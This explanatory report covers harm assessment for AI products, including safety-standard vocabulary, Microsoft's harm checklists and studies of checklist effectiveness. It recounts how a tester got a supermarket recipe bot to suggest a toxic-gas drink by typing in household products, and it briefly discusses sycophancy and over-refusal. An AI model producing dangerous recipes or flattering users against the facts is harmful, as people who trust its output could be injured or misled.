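# Assessing how AI products can harm people, and building safety limits into their interfaces

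## How a product comes to cause harm: the basic terms

Harm assessment for AI products means working out, usually before launch, how a product could harm people, and designing it to make that harm less likely. Teams often work from a checklist. They list the ways a chatbot, driving system or image generator could hurt someone, build limits into the interface, and tell users which uses are safe.

Most of the vocabulary is older than AI and comes from the engineers who wrote safety standards for machines, household goods and medical equipment. Two documents set it out. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, to guide anyone drafting a safety standard. ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), better known as ISO 14971, describes a process for managing the risks of medical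 devices, including software. Makers of other products can use it too.

A small case illustrates these terms. In June 2023 the New Zealand supermarket chain Pak'nSave launched the Savey Meal-bot, a free website for using up leftovers. A shopper entered at least three ingredients, and an AI model wrote a recipe (PAK'nSAVE, *Savey Meal-bot*, 2023). By August the bot had recommended a drink that gives off a toxic gas.

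### From hazard to harm

A **hazard** is a potential source of harm. In both standards, **harm** means that people are injured or their health suffers, or that property or the environment is damaged. This definition leaves out harms such as a ruined reputation or a broken friendship, so for AI products it is more useful to define harm as injury to a person's body, mind, relationships, reputation or standing, or damage to a community.

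A hazard can cause harm only when a person encounters it. This encounter is **exposure**, and the standards' term for the circumstance in which it happens is "hazardous situation". The **harm pathway** is the whole chain from the hazard, through a person's exposure, to the injury.

The Meal-bot's pathway to harm began at a text box. Liam Hehir, a political commentator, had seen odd recipes on social media and wondered whether the bot had any safety checks. He typed in water and two household products that are dangerous to mix, and the text box accepted them. A food editor quoted by Fox News had noticed that the bot tended to use as many of the entered ingredients as it could. A dangerous item that the text box accepted was therefore likely to end up in the dish.

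The hazard was the recipe the bot produced. It described an "aromatic water mix," and Newshub's *Pak'nSave's AI meal bot suggests recipes for toxic gas and poisonous meals* (2023) reports that it told the reader to serve the mix chilled and enjoy the fragrance. TRT World's *New Zealand supermarket AI meal planner app suggests poisonous recipes* points out that the recipe did not mention that inhaling the gas can damage the lungs or kill.

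Exposure would have come next, if the recipe had reached someone who trusted it. This could have been someone other than the person who typed in the ingredients, because users could save and share recipes. Mixing the drink would then have been what the standards call the hazardous event. Harm would have followed if the person mixing it, or anyone else in the kitchen, had breathed in enough of the gas.

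Nobody is known to have gone that far. Hehir was testing the bot, and *Incident 594* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, lists only "potential users" as the people harmed. But ISO/IEC caution that a product with few or no accidents does not necessarily carry a low risk.

### Intended use and foreseeable misuse

**Intended use** means the users, tasks and conditions the maker designed the product for. The Meal-bot was designed for an adult at home with leftover food. Before opening the tool, users had to confirm that they were at least 18 and agree to use it for producing recipes.

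**Foreseeable misuse** is use that the maker did not intend but that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour" (Guide 51). This includes the behaviour of all users, including children, elderly people and people with disabilities. The misuse can be deliberate or accidental.

Foodstuffs, the company behind Pak'nSave, responded to the publicity by saying that a small minority had used the tool "inappropriately and not for its intended purpose". That was true, but the standards also cover misuse that the maker could have predicted, and Foodstuffs plainly had predicted it. The company told Newshub that its safeguards already included rules to keep out items that were not ingredients, but those rules failed.

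Safety engineers use the term "abnormal use" for deliberate acts beyond any further reasonable control through the interface. In *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, van Vroonhoven, the convener of the working group responsible for that standard, gives sabotage as an example. Abnormal use would have been a better defence than the one Foodstuffs offered, but Pak'nSave soon found a simple further control, which counts against that defence. One set of notes in the AI Incident Database describes the incident as misuse of the AI because people would have to enter inedible things on purpose, although a machine-made classification in the same entry lists the AI as the main cause.

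A maker's marketing can also widen the range of foreseeable users. In December 2023, a company release published on Scoop, *Ham-azing! PAK'nSAVE's Savey Meal-bot Gets A Christmassy Update*, recommended the bot as holiday entertainment for children, who could learn to cook with a grown-up supervising. After that, anyone assessing the product had to treat children as foreseeable users.

### Putting a number on risk

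**Risk** combines the **probability** that harm occurs with the **severity** of that harm. Severity grades for medical devices range from discomfort, through injuries that heal, to permanent impairment and death. Teams often chart probability against severity to decide which risks they can accept and which they must reduce. ISO 14971 requires the maker to set criteria for that decision but does not specify an acceptable level of risk.

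Probability is easier to think about in two parts. QbDVision's *ISO 14971 process risk assessments part 2*, a software vendor's guide, gives the formula:

P = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that the situation leads to harm once it has arisen. In the vendor's example, P1 is the chance of a gas leak and P2 is the chance that the leak causes an explosion.

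Take the recipe bot, with invented numbers. Suppose that one session in 10,000 puts a toxic recipe in front of somebody who trusts it, so P1 = 0.0001. Suppose that one such person in 50 goes on to mix the drink and suffers an injury, while the others recognise the danger or get out of the room in time, so P2 = 0.02. Then:

P = 0.0001 × 0.02 = 0.000002

That is two injuries per million sessions. Over 100,000 sessions, the expected number of injuries is 0.2, so most likely nobody gets hurt. Over 50 million sessions, it is 100. The real bot was nearer the low end, with 113,158 sessions by February 2024, according to Newshub's *How to save money and waste less food* (2024), an article produced for Pak'nSave. The same flaw in a product with a worldwide audience would probably injure far more people, even with the same risk per session.

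The split also shows which probability a control lowers. A filter that catches 99 of every 100 toxic recipes lowers P1, while advice to open a window lowers only P2.

Dan O'Leary called the formula "pedagogical and not practical" in an exchange on a forum for regulatory specialists (Bills and O'Leary, 2023, *Probability of Occurrence*). He noted that it comes from an annex to ISO 14971 that creates no requirements. He has a point, and it probably applies more strongly to AI, because a team can seldom say before launch how often users will type something strange or how the model will respond. ISO's guidance on the standard (2020) has a section on risks whose probability nobody can estimate. In such cases a team has to rely mostly on severity, so a recipe that could kill deserves attention however unlikely it seems.

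### Why warnings come last

A limit in the product that stops, slows, redirects or restricts use at a point where harm could follow is a **safety boundary**. Whatever risk remains once the boundaries are in place is the **residual risk**. Guide 51 sets an order of priority for reducing risk:

1. Design the product so that the hazard is absent or smaller.
2. Add guards and protective devices against the hazards that remain.
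3. Give users information, such as instructions and warnings.

A safe design is likely to keep working because it is part of the product, but experience shows that even good guards can break down or people can get around them. Information works only if people follow it, and ISO/IEC state that it must not replace safe design or guards.

In August 2023 the Meal-bot relied on the second and third. Its guard, the set of rules against non-food items, failed. The Decoder's *GPT grocery bot generating poison recipes is a prime example* reported that the bot ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5, and that OpenAI's own chatbot, ChatGPT, refused a request for the same mixture when running on the same model. A company that builds on another company's model therefore cannot assume that its product will refuse everything the other company's chatbot refuses.

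The third measure was a notice telling users that no human had reviewed the recipes, that the company did not guarantee they were "suitable for consumption", and that users must rely on their own judgement. Under Guide 51, a warning should describe the hazard, the harm it can do and the consequences of ignoring the advice. The notice hardly qualified as a warning because it named no hazard. It also relied on users' judgement, although the users most at risk were those who did not know that the mixture was dangerous.

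A warning does not remove the hazard. Even a well-written one works only if the user notices it, understands it, believes that it applies, and still remembers it when they act. Researchers have run experiments to test how often warnings about AI succeed.

Pak'nSave moved up the order as it repaired the bot. Reporters who entered household products after the story broke got an error message about invalid ingredients, which suggests a stricter guard. The Decoder described a more thorough change, in which the company switched off typing and had shoppers choose from a fixed list of foods. The two accounts probably describe successive stages. The list is a change of design, since it gives users no way to submit a poison. It also limited the bot to foods that somebody had thought to include, and the company had to update it for Christmas with turkey, ham and pavlova.

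Some residual risk remained, because a recipe made entirely from supermarket food can leave the chicken undercooked or include something a guest is allergic to. The notice still provided some of the protection against dangers like these. Pak'nSave retired the bot in March 2025, after about 144,000 visits.

### Physical, psychological and social harm

The recipe bot put people at risk of physical harm, the kind the older standards handle best. AI products can also harm people's minds and social lives, and these harms differ in who suffers them, how soon they appear and how they could be measured. Two of the examples below come from *List of Harms*, an online catalogue adapted from a Microsoft list.

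| Kind of harm | Who suffers it | How soon it shows | How to measure it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | The user, or people nearby | Often within minutes or days | Medical records, counts of injuries, grades of severity | Someone follows the bot's recipe and inhales the gas |
| Psychological | Mostly the user, sometimes the family | Often over weeks or months | Clinical interviews, questionnaires repeated over time | A recommendation system tuned for long sessions leads to addiction |
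| Social | The user, a third party (someone the product affects who is not its user), or a whole group | At once if something spreads online, or slowly as trust wears away | Complaints, lost jobs or friendships, surveys of a community | A fitness app reveals a user's location on social media and exposes the user to public shaming |

A harm in one row can lead to a harm in another. For example, public shaming can cause depression, and depression can result in physical injury, so a team that stops at the first harm it finds may miss the worst one.

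Harms further down the table are harder to measure. A hospital can record a lung injury and usually identify its cause. A person whose mood has sunk over six months of using an app may also have lost a job in that time, and a questionnaire cannot easily separate the two causes. Damage to standing or trust has no agreed unit of measurement. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) write in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* that it is difficult to separate direct from indirect effects, and tangible from intangible ones. They add that, without laws or reporting standards, companies have little incentive to disclose the harms they know about. A team that ranks its hazards by what it can count will therefore tend to put physical injury at the top, even when another hazard is more serious.

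Warnings also can't protect third parties from social harm, because people who never open the product never see the notice. Only the design and the guards can protect them.

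## Microsoft's harm checklist, step by step

A team that wants to protect people who never open the product has to think of them while it can still change the design. Microsoft has published several documents for this. Harms Modeling is a brainstorming exercise for the start of a project. The Responsible AI Impact Assessment is a long form that Microsoft's internal rules required its teams to fill in. The AI guidance in Fluent, Microsoft's design system, covers the interface and includes a scoring system for pre-release reviews.

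### Harms Modeling

The exercise in Microsoft's *Foundations of assessing harm* begins with the team listing its customers and then everyone else the product affects, including bystanders, children and older adults. For each group, the team asks what those people value, how they should benefit and how the technology could hurt them. One person can do this alone, but Microsoft prefers that developers, designers, researchers and business managers do it together.

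The team then describes possible harms using four sentence patterns, for intended use, unintended use, system error and misuse. For Pak'nSave's recipe bot, a team might have used the unintended use pattern to write, "If a shopper tried to test the ingredient box with cleaning products, then someone else in the household could inhale a toxic gas." That sentence describes most of a harm pathway, and its writer would have had a reason to check what the box accepted.

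Microsoft's *Types of harm* lists 39 harms to prompt ideas, grouped under four headings: risk of injury, denial of consequential services (such as jobs, housing and credit), infringement on human rights, and erosion of social and democratic structures. Each entry has a description, some questions and an example. The table condenses the questions for physical injury, emotional or psychological injury, and "social detriment", Microsoft's term for damage to communities.

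| Category | Harm | Question for the team |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Overreliance on safety features | How might people depend on the product for their safety, and could it weaken human oversight? |
| Physical | Inadequate fail-safes | What happens to people if the product fails, and when could a human step in? |
| Physical | Exposure to unhealthy agents | What harm could come from making the components? |
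| Psychological | Overreliance on automation | What would depending solely on an artificial agent do to a person? |
| Psychological | Distortion of reality | Could someone use the product to alter media or physical surroundings? |
| Psychological | Reduced self-esteem, damaged reputation | Could someone use it to expose or misrepresent people? |
| Psychological | Addiction | Does it encourage use beyond the point where the user benefits? |
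| Psychological | Identity theft | How might someone impersonate a person with it? |
| Psychological | Misattribution | What happens to a person whom it wrongly links to an action? |
| Social | Amplified inequality | Could powerful people have too much influence over it? |
| Social | Stereotypes | Could biases in the data show up in the results? |
| Social | Loss of individuality | Could it amplify majority opinion and suppress other views? |
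| Social | Loss of representation | Does it restrict how people can identify themselves? |
| Social | Loss of skill | Could it make manual controls harder to reach or use? |

The examples vary in quality. In a good one, an automatic door fails to detect a wheelchair during an evacuation and traps the person inside, unless an override button is within reach. A designer can see both the danger and the remedy. The example for loss of individuality is a video game with too few options for customising a character, a harm that is hard to compare with being trapped during an evacuation.

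The team has to rank the harms, using four factors that Microsoft names. Severity is how acutely the technology could affect someone's well-being, and scale is how broadly the effect could spread across a population. Probability is how likely the effect is, and frequency is how often a person or group would experience it. Safety engineers already use probability and severity. Adding scale and frequency is useful because it draws attention to mild harms that reach many people or keep recurring.

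Microsoft gives no points for these factors and no rule for combining them, although the rule can decide the result. Suppose the recipe-bot team scores two harms from 1 to 5, with invented numbers:

| Possible harm | Severity | Scale | Probability | Frequency | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A toxic recipe poisons someone | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Remarks about calories distress users | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 72 |

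If the team ranks by severity, the poisoning comes first. If it adds the scores, the calorie remarks come first, and if it multiplies them, they lead by a wide margin. A team could defend any of these methods, but it should choose one before it sees the results.

### The Impact Assessment and its hospital example

The Impact Assessment ties possible harms to particular uses, people and remedies. Microsoft (2022) released the form as the *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template*. The accompanying guide (Microsoft, 2022) works through the example of HEROS, an imaginary product that predicts how long patients will stay in hospital. HEROS was trained on one hospital's records of medical histories, types of surgery, lengths of stay and staffing.

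The HEROS team starts by writing down every use it can think of, however outlandish. Allocating beds and scheduling nurses' shifts are intended uses, because the team designs and tests for them. But staff might turn patients away when the system predicts a full ward, and insurers might refuse to pay for days beyond the predicted stay. Microsoft calls these "unsupported uses", though they would be foreseeable misuse under Guide 51. Microsoft uses "misuse" only for cases such as staff hacking the system to change their shifts.

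A use needs special review if it could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. Microsoft calls this a Sensitive Use, and the team must report it to the company's Office of Responsible AI. The HEROS team decides that all of its uses qualify.

For each intended use, the team then has to show **fitness for purpose** by giving evidence that the system solves the problem better than the alternatives. For example, a spelling checker trained on American English may not suit other varieties of English. Microsoft accepts experiments, user research, conversations with experts and marketing reports as evidence, so a team could complete this part without measuring any of the system's predictions.

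The next step is to identify the stakeholders. The guide has ten prompts for finding them, covering everyone from the people who operate the system to passers-by and hackers. One member of the HEROS team proposes patients as the end users, but a colleague objects that staff operate the system and patients are the people it makes predictions about. The team then lists scheduled and emergency patients separately, which reveals risks that a single row for "patients" would have hidden. Emergency patients may arrive without a medical history and with a wide variety of injuries, so predictions for them may be less accurate, and the staff treating them may be under more stress.

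Every stakeholder gets a row for benefits and harms. A patient scheduled for surgery benefits from knowing the likely length of the stay, which helps with arranging childcare. The patient could be harmed if the system allocates beds without human approval, or if staff misread its predictions and free the bed too soon. The hazard is a prediction that underestimates the stay, exposure happens when someone schedules the bed based on it, and the harm is an incomplete recovery.

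In the section on adverse impact, the team records known limitations, predictable failures and possible misuse, and notes whether any of these would harm marginalised groups more than others. Microsoft suggests thinking like a hacker, guessing what a non-expert would assume about the system, and imagining a very negative news story about it.

Finally, the HEROS team gathers all the harms into one table and looks for mitigations. Where it can, the team matches each harm to one of the 17 goals then in Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rulebook. One harm is that the system may predict short stays for low-income patients even when they are seriously ill, because they may have a history of leaving hospital early when they could not afford to stay. The team plans to compare the system's performance for this group with its performance for others, and to reconsider the design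 if it finds a disparity.

That plan has two weaknesses. The team does not say how large a disparity would matter. And if poorer patients did leave early, a system that predicts early departures will score well for accuracy, so the team would also need a measure of how long those patients should have stayed.

### Fluent: scoring the interface

Microsoft's *Types of AI harm* gives designers a list of six categories. They mostly describe faults in an output or a screen, whereas Harms Modeling describes injuries to people. One category is **overreliance**, when a user accepts or acts on an AI output they should have checked or rejected. A common remedy is **friction**, a step such as a pause or a confirmation that designers add to make the user think before going on.

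| Category | What goes wrong | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate | The output is false, invented or misleading | A disclaimer, visible sources, friction before the user acts |
| Incomplete | The output leaves out something the user needs | Clearly limited tasks, a notice that the answer is partial |
| Biased | The output reflects unfair assumptions about people | Tests with varied groups of users, a way to flag bias |
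| Inappropriate or unsafe | The output is offensive or dangerous | Safeguards in the model, a report button that leads to the safety team |
| Non-transparent | The user cannot tell that AI is involved or what it drew on | AI labels, sources beside the text, a clear statement of scope |
| Overreliance | The user accepts the output without thinking | Caveats and source links beside the output, friction |

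Microsoft requires the disclaimer on all AI-generated content, with fixed wording: "AI-generated content may be incorrect. Check for accuracy." Fixed wording is easy to apply and audit, but a wrong drug dose gets the same disclaimer as a wrong film date. Like the recipe bot's notice, the disclaimer falls short of what Guide 51 expects of a warning.

Reviewers score each criterion from 0 to 3 and convert the total to a percentage, according to Microsoft's companion page, *Responsible AI*. A product is ready to ship at 90% or more and fails below 75%. Whatever its total, it also fails if it gets two or more zeros, or if it scores 0 or 1 on either preventing overreliance or telling users what an AI agent (a system that takes actions for them) can do.

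The rubric has nine scoring tables, so the maximum is 27 points if all of them apply. A product that scores 1 on overreliance and 3 on everything else gets 25 points, or 93%, and still fails. A product that scores 2 on every criterion gets 67% and also fails, even though Microsoft describes a 2 as enough for a minimum viable product.

This heavy weighting fits Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI*, which attributes the problem typically to designs that make errors hard to spot. But the scores depend on what appears on the screen, and nobody has to measure whether users verify anything. A score of 1 means that the disclaimer appears in only some places and nothing motivates users to review the output. A score of 2 means that most outputs have a disclaimer and users can verify the sources. In *AI-framed questioning*, a design example elsewhere on its site, Microsoft warns that measures against overreliance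 can backfire and tells teams to test them with actual users. The rubric would be stronger if it required that test.

### Which documents are current

The 2022 template and guide belong to a version of the Standard that Microsoft has since rebuilt. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) describes a new Standard with core requirements that always apply and others for particular scenarios. Microsoft offers the template and guide to other organisations on its tools page. They remain a good public example of the method, but a Microsoft team today probably uses something different.

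The Sensitive Use category has lasted better. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) lists almost the same three triggers. It reports more than 450 Sensitive Use reviews between July 2025 and June 2026, along with nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features.

Harms Modeling has a more modest status. Microsoft's *Responsible innovation*, the toolkit that includes it, presents its contents as early-stage practices shared for feedback. In the toolkit's entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, *Responsible innovation toolkit*, the section for examples of use is empty. The Fluent pages are undated, but their rules for agents suggest that they are fairly recent.

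### What a team can act on, and what the list misses

A team can answer the best items by looking at its own design. Two examples are "At what point could a human intervene?" and the template's question about the role of humans. The second has five possible answers, including that the system goes ahead unless a reviewer intervenes and that it waits until a person approves. For HEROS, the choice between these two could determine whether a nurse has to look at a bad prediction before the patient loses the bed. Fluent's disclaimer and its menu for reporting problems are also precise, since a reviewer can see at once whether they are there.

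Other items are too broad to guide decisions. Almost any product might reinforce some social norm, so a team learns nothing about what to build by answering "yes" to that question.

The most serious gap is harm that builds up through a relationship with the product. Harms Modeling touches on emotional dependence in its questions about addiction and sole reliance on an artificial agent, with the example of a person turning to a chatbot instead of a trained counsellor. The 2022 template has little on the subject beyond a general trigger for psychological injury. The Fluent rubric covers it under "voice and tone", where a product gets a 1 if its AI occasionally uses emotional language or implies a social bond with the user. With a 3 on everything else, that product scores 93% and is rated ready to ship, whereas a 1 on overreliance would have stopped it.

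Microsoft has one line on **sycophancy**, an AI system's tendency to agree with and flatter users even when they are wrong. It warns designers that sycophantic language "creates false familiarity and inflates trust". This addresses only tone, but a chatbot can also confirm a false belief in neutral language. User reports are unlikely to reveal this problem, because Fluent's suggested menu has no option for too much agreement and users who enjoy being agreed with have little reason to complain.

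Microsoft has since recognised part of the problem. According to its 2026 report, a new Sensitive Interactions Policy covers products that combine open-ended conversation with memory and personalisation. The policy requires techniques to prevent human-like behaviour, boundaries to help users avoid "emotional entanglement", and stronger safeguards for young people. The report describes it in only a few sentences, so teams at other companies have little to copy.

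Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (2025) sorts harms differently, into physical, psychological, economic and societal impacts, and impacts on individual autonomy. Anthropic weighs likelihood, scale, affected populations, duration, causality, the technology's contribution and how feasible mitigation is. Duration is a helpful addition for assessing dependence, which can take months to develop. Anthropic also treats excessive caution as a drawback, and reports that it cut unnecessary refusals by 45% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the post only summarizes an approach and includes no questions or form, so a product team would have to write its own.

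The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, wrote paired tables of harms and benefits to help regulators decide which uses of AI matter most. Several of its harms closely match Microsoft's. Its benefits include companionship for people who have no human company, and its harms include addiction that damages a person's relationships. A **companion chatbot**, one designed to hold a continuing personal or emotional relationship with its user, could score highly in both tables. That seems right, and it shows the team a trade-off they would miss if they only listed harms.

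### Why no score stops a launch

Neither Harms Modeling nor the Impact Assessment sets a level of risk at which a team must stop. Before signing off the 2022 form, reviewers confirm that people with different expertise contributed to it, and at least the project's manager checks that it is complete. The team discusses any unmitigated harms, but the form has no box for recording the residual risk or whether it is acceptable. Fluent's automatic fail blocks a release, but only for faults in the interface, so a product could pass with an approved disclaimer above advice that is wrong one time in ten.

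Microsoft does not explain why the checklist sets no numerical limit. One possible reason is that the same template has to serve spelling checkers and hospital systems, and no single number would suit both. The four rating factors also have no units, so there is nothing to set a limit on. Microsoft leaves hard cases to its reviewers' judgement. It may also be wary of publishing a figure that a court could later hold it to.

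Microsoft's case study of Copilot Health, a product that answers health questions, shows the result. The team realised that someone asking about calf pain might not mention a recent long flight, so they designed the product to ask follow-up questions. More than 250 clinicians helped evaluate it before Microsoft released it to selected US adults in May 2026. This is careful work, but the case study includes neither an error rate nor the error rate that would have delayed the release.

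In its entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment of its most advanced models if it finds a severe risk it cannot "sufficiently mitigate". Microsoft still decides what counts as sufficient.

Numerical ratings alone would not solve the problem. SCSP's tables use ratings from 1 to 5, but a system gets a 1 for physical injury if its safeguards are "adequate", and users choose how much weight to give each category. Sufficient warnings can even raise a system's score for physical health benefits.

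A better answer is for each team to set its own limit before it begins, as ISO 14971 requires of medical device makers. ISO/IEC 42005 (ISO/IEC, 2025), a guidance standard on AI impact assessment published in May 2025, takes a similar approach. Its clause on setting thresholds for sensitive uses, restricted uses and scales of impact leaves the organisation to choose the levels. The standard's final draft also includes a taxonomy of harms and benefits and an example template much like Microsoft's.

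The ISO/IEC draft is more specific about timing than Microsoft's 2022 form. Microsoft asked teams to review an assessment at least once a year, when they added an intended use, and before each new release stage. ISO/IEC advise organisations to consider a new assessment whenever the users, the data, the system's performance or its surroundings change, and to carry it out before making the change. Pak'nSave's Christmas update, which recommended the recipe bot to children, would have been a time to consider a new assessment.

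## Do checklists find harms before launch?

Repeating an assessment at the right moments helps only if it reveals dangers the team would otherwise miss. Few researchers have tested whether assessments of AI products do this. Surgery has a much better-tested checklist, but two large studies of it reached different conclusions.

### Two results from surgery

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. Staff go through them aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the operating room. They confirm, for example, that they have the right patient, that any antibiotics were given within the past hour, and that the sponge count is complete.

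In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) introduced a checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. They followed one group of patients before its introduction and another afterwards, until discharge or for up to 30 days. A larger test became possible when Ontario later required hospitals to publish how often they used a checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared three months of operations before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months afterwards.

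| | Eight hospitals | Ontario (101 hospitals) |
|---|---|---|
| Sample before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 109,341 and 106,370 procedures |
| Deaths | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |

Both falls in the first study were statistically significant, meaning chance alone is unlikely to explain them, but neither fall in Ontario was significant. The Ontario figures for deaths are compatible with anything from a reduction of about a fifth to a slight increase, so the checklist may have helped a little there, but they rule out the near-halving seen at the eight hospitals.

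Both results can be right, because the hospitals introduced checklists differently. Each of the eight hospitals had a local project leader, and the researchers told the hospitals where their care was deficient, sent a training video and visited in person. Most Ontario hospitals ran some kind of education programme, but the province did not require formal team training.

Ontario's hospitals also reported on themselves, claiming to use the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. Two studies give reason to doubt such figures. In *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues (2014) interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists, and found that staff reviewed the checklist inconsistently and often wrongly recorded it as complete. In *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists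 in Colorado*, Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015) found that hospitals reported checklists as standard practice, while a statewide survey indicated that use was patchy.

Some of the eight hospitals also had more room to improve. At one, in a lower-income country, the share of patients who received antibiotics properly rose from 30% to 96%, and complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%. Ontario started with a much lower death rate than the eight hospitals, and about 61% of its operations were day cases, compared with about 10% of theirs. At the four high-income hospitals among the eight, the fall in deaths from 0.9% to 0.6% could have been due to chance.

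People may also work more carefully when they know they are being studied. Neither study had a control group that could test this. At one high-income hospital, staff carried out all six tracked safety steps for 94% of patients both before and after the change, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork, chance or the effect of being studied might explain the drop. Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the operating room made no difference to the result, which is some evidence against the last explanation.

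A checklist probably helps when it gets people to do something useful that they were neglecting. If people are ordered to report completed checklists, they will report them whether or not they have changed how they work.

AI teams also have a harder task than surgeons, because much of an AI harm checklist consists of open questions and the team has to discover the hazards itself. Surgeons already know that infections and sponges left inside the body hurt patients, so they use each item on their checklist to confirm a known precaution.

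### Box-ticking inside companies

Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, worked with 48 practitioners to design a fairness checklist. Participants worried that a checklist would reduce difficult judgements to boxes that a busy team could tick without discussion. But work on fairness often depended on individual employees raising the subject on their own initiative, and participants thought a checklist could turn that work into a regular process and give those employees some backing.

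Other researchers later observed the feared box-ticking. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (RAI means "responsible AI"), Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation. Its governance staff had written templates, trained people and coached them. Even so, one data scientist skipped the fairness section of a template, and another team filled in its templates after finishing the work, solely to show clients that it had complied. A data scientist whom the researchers asked about possible concerns immediately said the project had none.

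Nahar and colleagues concluded that better forms would not help people who thought the exercise was irrelevant to them, so they tried "sticky stories", which are short, vivid accounts of harm that an engineer's own product might cause. In one, a system that schedules lift repairs learns that hardly anyone uses the accessible lift and keeps postponing its maintenance. The lift eventually breaks down and traps the one disabled employee who depends on it.

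To write the stories, a language model first lists people the product could affect, including some a developer would probably overlook, and pairs them with different types of harm. It drafts a story for each pair, then writes less predictable ones using the first drafts as examples of what to avoid. The software groups similar stories and samples from the smallest groups, where the unusual ones are. Finally, the model adds concrete detail and picks the two most severe stories.

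The researchers tested the stories on 29 practitioners, most of whom were not already advocates of responsible AI. Each analysed one of their own projects using two fairness goals from Microsoft's impact assessment guide. Everyone did the first task without stories. For the second, some received sticky stories and others ordinary ones that a language model had written from a single prompt.

| Average per person | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
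|---|---|---|
| Minutes on first task, then second | 7.5, then 8.3 | 5.4, then 16.6 |
| Harms listed in first task, then second | 1.46, then 1.31 | 1.31, then 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

This is good evidence that the right example can make a reluctant engineer think longer and more broadly. The few participants who already cared about the subject did about equally well with either kind of story, so a company that tests its checklist only on such people may get a misleading result.

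The study is weaker evidence about safety. The researchers counted and categorized the harms but did not measure how likely or serious they were. The tasks covered only the fair allocation of resources and demeaning or stereotyped outputs, so the study did not test whether stories help teams anticipate a poisoning. A facilitator was present while participants thought aloud, which probably made them more diligent than they would be at work. Two months later, the researchers wrote to 25 participants, and nine replied. The six respondents who had read sticky stories generally described changes to their work, such as stricter checks on training data, but people who had changed something may have been more inclined to reply.

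Choosing the most severe stories also has drawbacks. In a separate check, with most of the rating done by a language model, 89% of sticky stories were rated relevant to the product, compared with 98% of ordinary ones. Some sticky stories were too dramatic to be believable. A team that reads only about catastrophes could also neglect milder harms that happen every day.

### Matching a product to past incidents

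Sticky stories are invented, so an engineer can dismiss them as far-fetched more easily than real incidents. Among earlier tools, AHA! (2023) uses a language model to invent examples of how an AI system's failures could hurt different groups of people, while Farsight (2024) draws on real incidents. As a developer writes a prompt for an AI application, Farsight retrieves reports of past incidents that resemble the prompt. It also suggests uses, affected people and harms, which the developer can edit.

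Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, put more work into deciding which incidents are relevant. Their system draws on 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies, and 10,443 products listed on the website Product Hunt. OpenAI's model GPT-4o describes every product and incident using the same eight features, such as the type of technology, the field of use and the intended users. The system then scores each incident for a given product:

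relevance = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + βₜs + b)

Each *m* is 1 if the product and the incident share a given feature and 0 if they don't, while *s* measures how similar their written descriptions are. The weights β and the constant *b* are learned from examples. The function σ converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Of the eight features, sharing a type of technology has the largest weight, 1.18, and sharing a way of interacting with the user has the smallest, 0.49.

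RiskLens matched a digital wallet that stores receipts with an incident in which users of a chatbot service could see other people's private conversations and account details. A simpler system that compared only the descriptions matched the wallet with a dispute about the images used to train an image generator. The chatbot incident is more useful to someone building a wallet, even though a chatbot is a different kind of product.

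GPT-4o chose the RiskLens recommendation in 212 of 246 such comparisons (86.2%). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-4o had also rated the examples RiskLens learned from. One of the researchers judged 50 of the pairs by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them, which is reassuring, though the sample is small.

Tang and colleagues also asked 21 people with AI experience, all graduate students or researchers, to draw a plan for assessing a product's risks, then revise it after using the tool. Participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and confidence. One said the first attempt had been a "gut feeling", and that the incident reports made the judgement easier to defend. But there was no control group, and only the participants rated the plans. Spending more than an hour on a plan might have led them to improve it, or just to rate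 it higher, even without the tool.

### Asking people outside the team

In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) start from faults in an AI system and ask people what harm might follow. The faults they use are five kinds of bias, including representation bias and deployment bias. Representation bias occurs when the training data leave out part of the population. Deployment bias occurs when people use a system in a setting it was not designed for, such as letting it make decisions when it was meant only to assist.

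The researchers identify who is involved in each field and write short scenes in which a bias affects a particular kind of person. Human participants and a language model then judge which harms could result. Their answers go into a grid, with the people affected along one side and the biases along the other. When the researchers tried this on disease diagnosis and hiring, the harms identified for the same bias varied with the setting and the person's role.

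One argument for this method is that a patient or job applicant may think of everyday consequences that a specialist overlooks. The grid could also help a team decide what to fix, since it connects each harm to a fault in the data, the model or the way people use the model. But it records only which harms people find plausible, so many participants may expect a harm that is rare in practice while all of them miss a common one.

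### A checklist for mental health chatbots

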